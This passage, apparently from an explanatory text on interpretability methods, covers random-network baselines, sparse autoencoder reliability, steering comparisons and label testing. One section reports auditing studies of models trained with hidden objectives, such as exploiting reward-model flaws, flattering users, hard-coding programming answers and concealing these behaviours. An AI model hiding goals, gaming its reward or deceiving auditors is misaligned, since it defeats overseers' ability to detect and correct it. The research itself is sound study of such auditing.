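A low p-value doesn't mean the difference is large. If a hundred random networks all score between 84.9 and 85.1 per cent and the trained one scores 85.3, the p-value is 0.0099, but training has added only about 0.3 points.

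*The Dead Salmons* reports three trials of the test, each with 100 random networks. Probes for sentiment in the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The probe had to fit 768 weights from about 900 sentences, so its scores were probably noisy, and the later layers did score somewhat higher than the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers.

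In the third trial, a probe on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any other processing. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in location. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly above 45. By the final layers, the gap between the trained and random networks was about 25 times the spread among the random networks. Pythia does learn something about geography in its later layers, but much of what the probe found there was already in the embeddings, and a comparison only with guessing would have missed this.

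### Automated labels for random networks

Sparse autoencoders face the same problem, and it became widely known through Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used four versions of each network:

- the normal trained network
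- one with every weight replaced by random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights they replaced
- one with the weights replaced in the same way except for those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens
- the network as it was before its first training step

A further control used the trained network but gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred, so a latent couldn't even learn to respond to a particular word.

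For each autoencoder, they picked 100 latents at random, out of about 262,000 for the largest model. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a label for each latent based on the texts that activated it most. The same model was then given passages with certain words marked, and predicted from the label alone whether the latent was active on those words. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

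In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and only the noise control was near 0.5. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also often similar for the two networks. The automated score also didn't reveal when an autoencoder was bad. Heap and colleagues trained one with a very small dictionary and only four active latents per token, and it rebuilt the activations much worse but scored about as well on its labels.

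One latent from the untrained network has a label that begins "Nouns denoting people who train others". The three texts that activated it most all contain the word "trainers", but one is about a tennis club, one about medical simulators called task trainers, and one about Asics shoes. The latent detects the word, and the labelling model supplied one of the word's meanings. The label would still score well if it were tested on other texts about tennis clubs.

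Heap and colleagues measured token entropy, which is how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. It is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all tokens, where p is a token's share of the activity. A latent that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activity equally between "rain", "drizzle", "storm" and "umbrella" has an entropy of 2. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed lower in random networks, which is consistent with their latents mostly detecting single words.

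The noise control had the highest entropy, yet its latents meant nothing, so high entropy isn't enough by itself. The trained networks differed in that some of their latents had both high entropy and good label scores. Even this combination is a rough measure of abstraction. A latent that divides its activity equally between "rain", "Rain" and "rains" has an entropy of about 1.6 but is hardly more abstract than one that detects "rain" alone.

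Heap and colleagues tested one family of models, with texts from one collection and one labelling model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, have since found high label scores for a random GPT-2 as well, using a different labelling model. They could still tell the random network from the trained one by retraining the autoencoder from different random starts. In one layer of the trained GPT-2, about 45 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the new autoencoders, and 8 per cent reappeared in almost none. The latents from the random network did not recur. In the trained network, the unstable latents resembled those that Heap and colleagues found in random networks more than the stable ones did. Among latents with good label scores, 39 per cent of the labels for unstable ones mentioned a "substring", meaning a fragment of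 spelling, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

Some methods find few or no concepts in random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts directly in the numbers that make up an activation, without an autoencoder, and counts a concept as found if its detection score reaches 0.75 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. It found none of 175 concepts in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in a random Mistral 7B. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for the random models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between the input embeddings, which random layers pass on. It used only one random version of each model, so the scores don't show how much random versions vary, but that variation is unlikely to explain a gap of about 0.16 or more in all three models.

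### Choosing what to randomize

A researcher can randomize less than the whole network, or something other than its weights. Each choice answers a different question.

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Did training add anything beyond the text, the network's design and the fitted probe? |
| Embeddings kept, other weights random | Did the later layers add anything to the trained embeddings? |
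| One block reset to random weights | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Does the finding depend on individual neurons? |
| Labels shuffled | Could the probe have scored this well with no link between activations and concept? |
| Checkpoint saved early in training | Did the finding need the whole of training, or only the beginning? |
| Same design trained on other data | Did it matter what the network was trained on? |

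Some of these nulls can't test some claims. For example, rotating the activations makes no difference to a linear probe trained afterwards. The activations for the rain and wedding letters, (3, 4) and (4, −3), had components of 5 and 0 along the rain direction, (0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn changes the activations to (−4, 3) and (3, 4), but a new probe can use the direction (−0.8, 0.6), along which the components are still 5 and 0. The first neuron's value on the rain letter, however, changes from 3 to −4, so rotation is a good null for a claim that one particular neuron tracks rain.

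Shuffled labels are often too easy to beat. The probe on the random BERT would probably beat them, because its activations carry information about sentiment. *PhysSAE* (2026) describes a similar problem in networks trained to solve the equations of physics. The concepts in that study change gradually from place to place, and shuffling removes this smoothness, as it did with the shuffled books, so every concept passed the test easily. The paper instead used five untrained networks and other networks trained on different equations, 20 in all for most comparisons, and required the trained network to beat the 95th percentile of their scores. With 20 scores, common software puts that percentile just above the second-highest score, so a network could pass even if one of the 20 scored higher. The formula above would give that result a p-value of 0.095.

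How the random weights are drawn also matters. Training changes the size of a network's weights, and in the study by Heap and colleagues, networks with random weights of the trained size behaved more like the trained network than the checkpoint saved before training did. A gap between the trained network and the untrained checkpoint could therefore come partly from the difference in weight size.

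A network trained on something else is often the more useful comparison, because a random network lacks so much besides the concept in question. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares small models' activations with recordings from people's brains. It uses random networks to ask whether training improves the match at all, but its main comparison is between models trained on simple stories and models trained on computer code. A researcher who claims that a network learned sentiment from reviews could likewise train a second network on weather reports. (It is also possible to randomize parts of the autoencoder and leave the network alone, as Korznikov and colleagues did.)

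### What a tie means, and what a gap means

Heap and colleagues object to their own result on the grounds that a random network still performs a computation, which an autoencoder may be describing correctly. Suppose the network's input for a text is 3 times one direction plus 4 times another. Multiplying it by a matrix of random weights changes both directions, but the result is still 3 times the first new direction plus 4 times the second. Only a few of the vocabulary's tens of thousands of words occur at a time, so the input is already the kind of sparse sum that autoencoders are designed to find. Random layers may also make activations sparser than their input. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations in small simulations and didn't decide between them.

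The objection is right that the label "trainers" would be accurate for the latent in the untrained network, and somebody could use the latent to find texts that contain the word. Random networks represent a great many words by the weakest of the four standards for representing a concept, which requires only that somebody can predict the concept from the activations. But because the trained and untrained networks tied, the score isn't evidence that the trained network learned something.

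A tie between a trained network and a random one isn't evidence that the trained network learned nothing. Both may pass on the word "trainers" and get the same label score, even if the trained network then uses the word to decide what to write next. Researchers need to intervene on the network to test whether it uses the word, and even then some causal methods can produce explanations for random networks.

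Earlier studies had found clear gaps between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that label scores separated trained single-layer models from random ones. Heap and colleagues found a similar gap in their smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low, but it narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on a network that had learned from transcripts of chess games. Shi and colleagues report that the best of these autoencoders scored 0.85 out of 1 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for autoencoders on a random network. On a measure of how well single latents matched properties of the board, the scores were 0.48 and 0.11.

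The chess result makes sense if random networks mainly pass on what is visible in the individual words. The word "awful" reveals a good deal about a review, but no single move in a transcript shows where all the pieces stand, so a network has to combine the moves to work that out. One exception supports this explanation: probes on a random network scored 0.89 at telling whether a player could still castle, a special move available only until the king or rook has moved. That depends largely on how far the game has gone, which is easy to read from the transcript. Researchers should therefore expect random networks to tie with trained ones on concepts that the text names outright, and probes for those concepts most need the comparison with a random network.

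Some scores can't be used to compare a trained network with a random one. Shi and colleagues describe a standard test of autoencoders on which a random language model did better than the trained one. The test scores each network relative to the accuracy of its own probes, and that accuracy was much lower in the random network, so the researchers who ran the test warned against reading much into the result.

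A large gap between the trained and random networks can also mislead, because training changes many things at once. Suppose the probe from the farmer's letters sorts 93 per cent of new letters correctly in the trained network, and between 70 and 76 per cent in twenty copies with random weights. Training may have improved the probe's accuracy only by grouping "frost", "ploughing" and "early dark" together, which lets the probe detect November.

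## Comparing the finding with simpler methods and with known answers

A probe that sorts 93 per cent of new letters correctly does better than guessing, and it may also do better than twenty random networks, but it could still be no better than a list of weather words. A researcher can find out by giving the same task to a simpler method. It also helps to test the probe or autoencoder on data or networks in which somebody has planted a concept, because then the right answer is known.

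### Random labels for probes

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Researchers were training probes to predict each word's part of speech from a network's activations, and a powerful enough probe can memorize the answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang therefore invented control tasks, which give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that it keeps wherever it occurs, so "rain" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these labels right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

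Suppose a linear probe gets 95 per cent of the real labels right and 70 per cent of the random ones, so its selectivity is 25 points. A probe with an extra layer gets 96 and 92 per cent, so its selectivity is 4 points. The second probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network because it does nearly as well on random labels. Hewitt and Liang found this pattern in real probes. The choice of measure also affected what they could conclude about the network. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at predicting parts of speech, while probes on the second were much more selective.

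A selective probe can still have learned the wrong concept. If the farmer's letters were labeled at random, a linear probe would get about half of the new letters right. The probe that may be detecting November therefore has a selectivity of 93 − 50 = 43 points.

Researchers still report selectivity, but they now also compare probes with methods that never see the activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen ways of detecting 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Each method that needed examples got 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. Linear probes averaged 0.940, and the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept scored 0.942. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

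The test was harder than a search for keywords, because some texts without the concept used a related word in another sense. In a test for rivers, for example, a text about savings might use "bank". Even so, using the activations improved on word counts by less than three points. A reader who sees only the 0.940 would probably assume a much larger improvement. Wu and colleagues note that word counts benefit from regularities in the texts, which another language model had written, so the gap might be wider on ordinary writing.

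### Lucky matches in a large dictionary

Choosing the best of a sparse autoencoder's 73,728 latents is also a way of fitting the data, even though it involves no probe. Suppose none of the latents has anything to do with rain, and a researcher correlates how active each one is on 100 letters with whether each letter mentions rain. A typical correlation will be about 0.1 in either direction, but the strongest will be about 0.43. With 1,000 letters, the strongest will be about 0.14.

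These figures assume that the latents vary independently of rain and of each other, and that their values roughly follow a bell curve. Overlap between latents changes the figures little. If the 73,728 latents are equivalent to only 10,000 independent ones, the best correlation over 100 letters is still about 0.39.

The bell curve matters more, because real latents are inactive on most texts. Suppose 5 of the 100 letters mention rain and each latent is active on 3 letters at random. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 letters out of 100, and in 10 of them all three letters mention rain. Among 73,728 latents, we should expect four or five to be active only on rain letters. Each would have a correlation of 0.77 with rain, and anyone who read its top texts would find rain in all of them.

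The remedy is again to test the chosen latent on new texts. If its correlation with rain arose by chance, the correlation on 100 new letters would be about zero, give or take 0.1.

### Autoencoders with random parts

New texts remove luck of this kind, but a latent could also predict a concept on new texts because the dictionary is so large that some latent always will, whatever its directions are. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by fixing parts of the autoencoder at random values and training the rest. The vectors that determine when each latent is active make up the encoder, and the dictionary's directions make up the decoder. There were three baselines:

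- In the frozen decoder, the directions stay random, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- In the frozen encoder, the vectors that decide when a latent is active stay random. The thresholds and the directions are learned.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

The table gives results for BatchTopK, a common design, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. The probing scores measure how accurately the best latent, or the best five, can predict a concept such as sentiment. The editing score measures how well changing latents alters one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

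| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' paper did as well as the fully trained autoencoder on everything. They write that the baselines match it, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one.

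The gaps also look smaller than they are because the scales don't start at zero. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing tasks. With five latents, the trained autoencoder scores 0.35 above guessing and the best baseline 0.30, so the baseline achieves about 85 per cent of the improvement. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. Measured above 0.5, the frozen decoder achieves only a quarter of the trained autoencoder's improvement. In the other two layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at editing, so a tie there shows only that no version could edit much.

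The significance tests show the same pattern. The trained autoencoder did significantly better than a baseline in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison had three training runs on each side, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline overall, but it is far from random. If a vector of length 1 keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, its component at right angles to the start has length √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, and training can choose that component's direction freely. For example, a vector that begins at (1, 0) can end at (0.8, 0.6). In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost at right angles to any given concept's direction, so the trained vector can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that direction, while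 two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine of 0.02.

The soft-frozen version's encoder is also free to learn, and the encoder alone determines which texts activate a latent. So it is unsurprising that its latents scored nearly the same as trained ones on automated interpretability, 0.88 against 0.90. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. At a cosine of 0.95, where training controls only 0.31 of each vector's length, the explained variance was 0.69 and the editing score was 0.68. When the decoder vectors were fixed at the same kind of random directions, the figures were 0.43 and 0.56. The small learned part therefore produces much of the performance, which weakens the suggestion that random directions are enough. But the editing score is nearly the same for a dictionary whose directions are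 mostly random as for one that training has shaped freely. Someone who reports a score of 0.7 as evidence that a latent has the network's own direction for a concept needs to show that the soft-frozen version scores lower.

### Steering against simpler baselines

Wu and colleagues also compared steering methods. They took 500 concepts from a public list of labels for Gemma's autoencoders and tried to make the model bring each concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

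The table shows each method's average score for steering, alongside its score for detecting the same concepts.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | – |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | – |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
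| Autoencoder latent chosen with the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting beat the autoencoder, but this is weak evidence about what the network represents, since developers trained the network to follow instructions. The difference between averages also beat it, which is stronger evidence against the autoencoder. If a latent had the network's own direction for a concept, subtracting one average from another should hardly produce a better one. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which tend to describe single words. The table offers some support for this, since choosing the latent with the same 144 examples that the other methods used raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. But it did not improve steering. The probes show the same split even more clearly, so a direction that detects a concept very well may be almost useless for producing it.

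*Steering LLMs?*, a reply from May 2026, attributes more of the problem to the labels. It uses posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, which users have tagged with topics such as "baseball". A latent predicts a tag for a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. The method scores how well each latent's predictions agree with the users' tags, drops tags with too few posts and latents that seem to have little effect on the output, and keeps the 50 best matches. On several forums, these latents steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored 0.58 to 0.60 on that model and autoencoder latents scored 0.14 to 0.19. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07.

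A latent that matched "baseball" by luck would be unlikely to make the model write about baseball, so successful steering is good evidence that most of these matches were real. The matches were also nearly as good without the check on the output, so the latents chosen for agreeing with people's tags already had the right effect. The answers could still be odd. With the "China" latent turned up, the model recommended Beijing when asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama.

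The reply doesn't refute the original result, because the two tested different things. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 published labels, good and bad. The reply used only the best matches, and its tags were easier concepts, since prompting scored higher on them too. The method also did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well. Some latents do pass, but a published label deserves little trust until someone tests its latent.

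Filtering the original list helps only a little. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports a method for discarding pairs of latent and label that are unlikely to steer, based on both what activates the latent and how the latent affects the output. On AxBench's 500 concepts in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, filtering raised the steering score by 23 per cent, from 0.140 to roughly 0.17, which is slightly below the 0.178 that the difference between averages had scored in that layer.

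A high interpretability score is also a poor guide to which autoencoders will steer well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and ranked them by interpretability and by how well they steered. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair, the autoencoder with the better interpretability score steers better about 65 per cent of the time. They then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence about its next word. These latents steered much better, and among them the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared.

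### Whether a second training run finds the same latent

A sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, so a researcher can retrain it from different ones and see whether the rain latent comes back. Often it doesn't. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each, trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their latents. Autoencoders with older designs that penalize total activity shared more of their latents than those with newer designs that fix the number of active latents.

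To count the latents that the two dictionaries have in common, Paulo and Belrose used one-to-one matching, which pairs the latents so that the total of the cosines is as large as possible. If each latent were matched to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, several could be matched to the same one. Suppose latent A has cosines of 0.9 with latent C and 0.8 with latent D, and latent B has cosines of 0.85 with C and 0.1 with D. One-to-one matching pairs A with D and B with C, for a total of 1.65. Pairing A with C, the closest pair, would leave B with D, for a total of 1.0.

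Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same matching to measure how the amount of training data affects agreement. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. A latent counted as shared if it had the same counterpart whether matched by encoder or decoder vectors, with a cosine above 0.7 both times. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the shared proportion rose from 2.2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 16.9 at 25 million and 28.9 at 50 million. For an older design, it rose from 28 to 47 per cent.

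Most other measures did not detect this. The autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, and its individual latents predicted concepts about as well. In some settings its labels scored higher. A researcher relying on these measures would think the small run was good enough, although almost none of its latents closely matched those of the large one.

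A looser standard can make agreement look much better. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave the same counterpart for 67 per cent of latents, but such a counterpart may have little in common with the original. In an example Ghosh and colleagues give from the older design, the small run's latent is for words about cancer and medical research, while its counterpart is for mathematical expressions and code. The average cosine for this pair was between 0.4 and 0.6.

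Even the strict percentages may be too high as estimates for independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2782, for example). With thousands of latents in each dictionary, that would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random values. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder vectors stay close to their starting values early in training, so a shared start would make the finished dictionaries more alike.

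Two runs can disagree about individual latents even when both have found the same plane, because they may choose different axes for it. One might have latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the other along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The best matching gives cosines of 0.6, so neither latent counts as shared, although both dictionaries describe the same two dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues retrained autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that the latents that failed to recur lay in small subspaces that recurred. When only the plane recurs, the researcher can claim that the network uses the plane, but has no grounds for calling one axis in it the rain direction.

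Agreement between runs also doesn't show that a latent's label is correct, because every run may share the same flaw in the data or in the method, as Jockers's random halves shared the same filter.

### Planted directions

None of these comparisons can measure how many of the network's concepts an autoencoder has missed, because nobody has a list of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by making artificial activations from directions they choose themselves. Korznikov and colleagues picked 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match how the activations were made.

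When all the directions were equally common, the TopK design found 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. In a more realistic version, the most common directions occurred in about 6 activations in 100 and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs then explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other three between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them common. A direction that hardly ever occurs contributes hardly any error, so training does little to encourage a latent for it. This is a problem for anyone looking for deception, which may be rare in the texts used to train autoencoders.

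Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be even harder, because their planted directions occurred independently of each other and real concepts don't. But their test was harder in another way, because its active directions interfered with each other more, and this may have caused some of the failures. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.1, so 20 active directions of strength 1 add about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 of interference to the component along any other direction. With 160 active directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the interference would be about 0.26.

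The ranking was the same on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark with correlated planted features. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a planted feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three. But on real activations TopK had no such advantage, and versions of it with random parts again came close to the trained one, so success on planted directions doesn't guarantee much about a language model. Every concept in the planted data is also a direction, so the benchmark can't show what an autoencoder does with concepts arranged in a ring, such as the months.

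### Searching for a planted behaviour

Researchers can also plant something in a real language model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and gave it to four teams. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and ordinary conversation. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find it. This is good evidence that the extra access helped, but it doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed. A human audit is also hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer can't search for it again.

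In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent that started fresh on each attempt. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and not to admit it. In each attempt, the agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned one version with the help of one extra tool and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts for each combination of version and tool.

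The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best conversational ones, and sparse autoencoders added little on any type of model. One attempt to steer the models towards honesty reduced success to 22 per cent, because the steered models generated false reports of faults and the agent wasted time on these.

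Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case in which the autoencoder did help. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose latents pointed it towards regulation and criticism of government. If the autoencoder made no difference, an advantage at least that large would occur about once in 130 comparisons, and there were 56 models, so this result could be luck. Luck is less likely given that the latents led the agent to the right question. However, with each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the same model.

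In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the autoencoder. One model cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected answers, and its active latents included one for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. This was a failure of the agent and the tool combined, and a more capable agent might have used the same clue. The failure is still informative for judging a claim about a latent, because an accurate label didn't lead the agent to the behaviour.

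Ten guesses is also a generous allowance, because many people would list flattery as a likely fault before asking the model anything. The right baseline would be an agent that makes its ten guesses without contacting the model, just as word counts are the right baseline for a probe.

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than ones that arise by accident, and *AuditBench* shows that the method of planting also matters. When models had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, attempts to find the behaviour succeeded 51 per cent of the time on average across the tools. When models had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training, the success rate was 22 per cent, and 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than conversation alone.

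*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. It compares 33 models trained on a narrow subject with the same models before that training. The difference between their activations revealed the subject, even on unrelated text. These traces were strong enough to mask the traces of the ordinary training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A model that picked up a tendency to deceive from thousands of different tasks would probably have a fainter, more scattered trace. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of test models, as long as the planted behaviour survives.

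Planted concepts still differ from natural ones in some ways, even when other data is mixed in. Each of the 14 behaviours fits in a sentence because someone wrote that description first and trained the model to match it. In ordinary training, a network forms concepts without anyone choosing their boundaries, and some of them may have no short description in English. A method could find every planted behaviour and still give one of these natural concepts a simple but wrong label.

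## Testing a label on text that did not produce it

An analyst usually labels a latent after reading the texts on which it is most active. Suppose a latent is active on 2,000 letters in an archive, and the analyst reads the top twenty and labels it "rain" because they all describe storms. Those twenty are only the top 1 per cent of the letters on which the latent is active, they come from a single archive, and the analyst read them expecting to find a theme. Any of these facts could lead to a label that fits the twenty letters but fails on most of the others.

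### What the strongest examples leave out

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had a language model label latents in different ways, including from the passages that activated them most strongly and from passages sampled across the whole range of activation. For one latent, the label from the strongest-activating passages was about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect other things. The label from the wider sample also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". Another language model then used each label to predict which new passages activated the latent. It was right 74 per cent of the time with the narrow label and 93 per cent with the wide one.

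The difference was visible because the test passages came from each tenth of the latent's activation range. Testing only the passages that activated the latent most strongly would have hidden it. Paulo and colleagues criticize earlier work for using only such passages both to write labels and to test them.

A wider sample doesn't always produce a better label. Another latent was most active on passages about food, often leftovers, and a label describing them that way was right 89 per cent of the time. Given passages from the whole range of activation, the labelling model produced a vague label about prepositions and articles, which was right 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. So the passages that activate a latent most strongly can be a good source of hypotheses, as long as the label is tested on other passages.

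An analyst might reasonably disregard weak activity and claim that the latent indicates rain whenever it is strongly active. That claim is narrower, so the label should include the cut-off. Anyone who uses the latent to search for rain needs to know that it indicates rain only above, say, half its maximum activity.

### Finding the word that does not belong

Scholars who use topic models have the same problem, because they name a topic after reading its most probable words. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised a test of whether those words belong together at all. It doesn't require anyone to name the topic:

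1. Take the five most probable words in a topic.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another one.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask people which one doesn't belong.
4. Record the share of people who pick the intruder.

Most people readily pick "apple" as the odd one out in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the other five words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and each person has a one in six chance of being right. Chang and colleagues gave each set of six words to eight paid workers. If all eight guess, four or more of them will pick the odd one out only about 3 per cent of the time.

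One topic from *New York Times* articles consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic. A scholar who had already decided the topic was politics might have overlooked the word.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. Researchers had usually judged such models by how well they predicted the words of articles kept out of training. The correlated topic model generally predicted best but did worst when workers tried to spot the intruder. In general, models that predicted better had less readable topics. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the test itself may explain part of the correlated model's poor result. That model finds topics that tend to occur together, so an intruder from a related topic might not look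 out of place.

The same test would work for a latent. A researcher could show people five passages on which it is active and one on which it isn't, and ask them to pick the odd one out. Unlike Stanley Fish's students, who were told that the list of surnames was a poem, these readers would not be given a theme to look for. If they succeed, the five passages have something in common, but a theme shared by the top five may not extend to the next five hundred.

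### One neuron, three themes

The theme may also come from the corpus, the collection of texts that the analyst searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neurons in the last layer of the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about what particular songs meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. An analyst who searched only one of these collections would have had a convincing label and no reason to doubt it.

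Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were a neuron's strongest examples or a random selection. The two annotators who read each set both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons but only 4 of the 29 random sets, so the neurons' top sentences did have something in common. But both annotators also found patterns in 27 of the 33 sets from random directions in the activation space. Reading the top sentences therefore gave no sign that neurons were more meaningful than random directions.

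Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activity is the first number in a two-number activation. A farmer's letters about rain lie around (6, 1), those about the harvest around (2, 5), and those about family around (1, −4). A merchant's letters about debts lie around (7, −9) and those about shipping around (3, −12). The letters that activate the neuron most are all about rain in the farmer's collection and all about debts in the merchant's. The network places letters on the same subject close together, and in each collection one of these groups happens to lie furthest along the neuron's axis. Almost any other direction would also have some group at its far end. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the patterns their annotators noticed came mainly from such groups.

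They also found some directions that kept their meaning. They divided the sentences into five bands by how active a neuron was, then checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single corpus, it did so for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. The frequency rose in all four corpora, or fell in all four, for about 1.6 per cent of pairs, which is far more than chance would produce across four corpora but a small fraction of the rate within any one.

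A change of theme doesn't always count against a label. A collection of tax law may never mention rain, so even a correctly labelled rain latent will have top passages there about something else. The analyst should compare activation strengths as well as themes. If storms activate the latent at 10 and nothing in the tax law activates it above 1, the label can still be right. In BERT, the range of the top ten activations in one corpus overlapped with the range in another in 38 per cent of comparisons, so differences in strength could not have explained all the changes of theme.

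### How a language model scores a label

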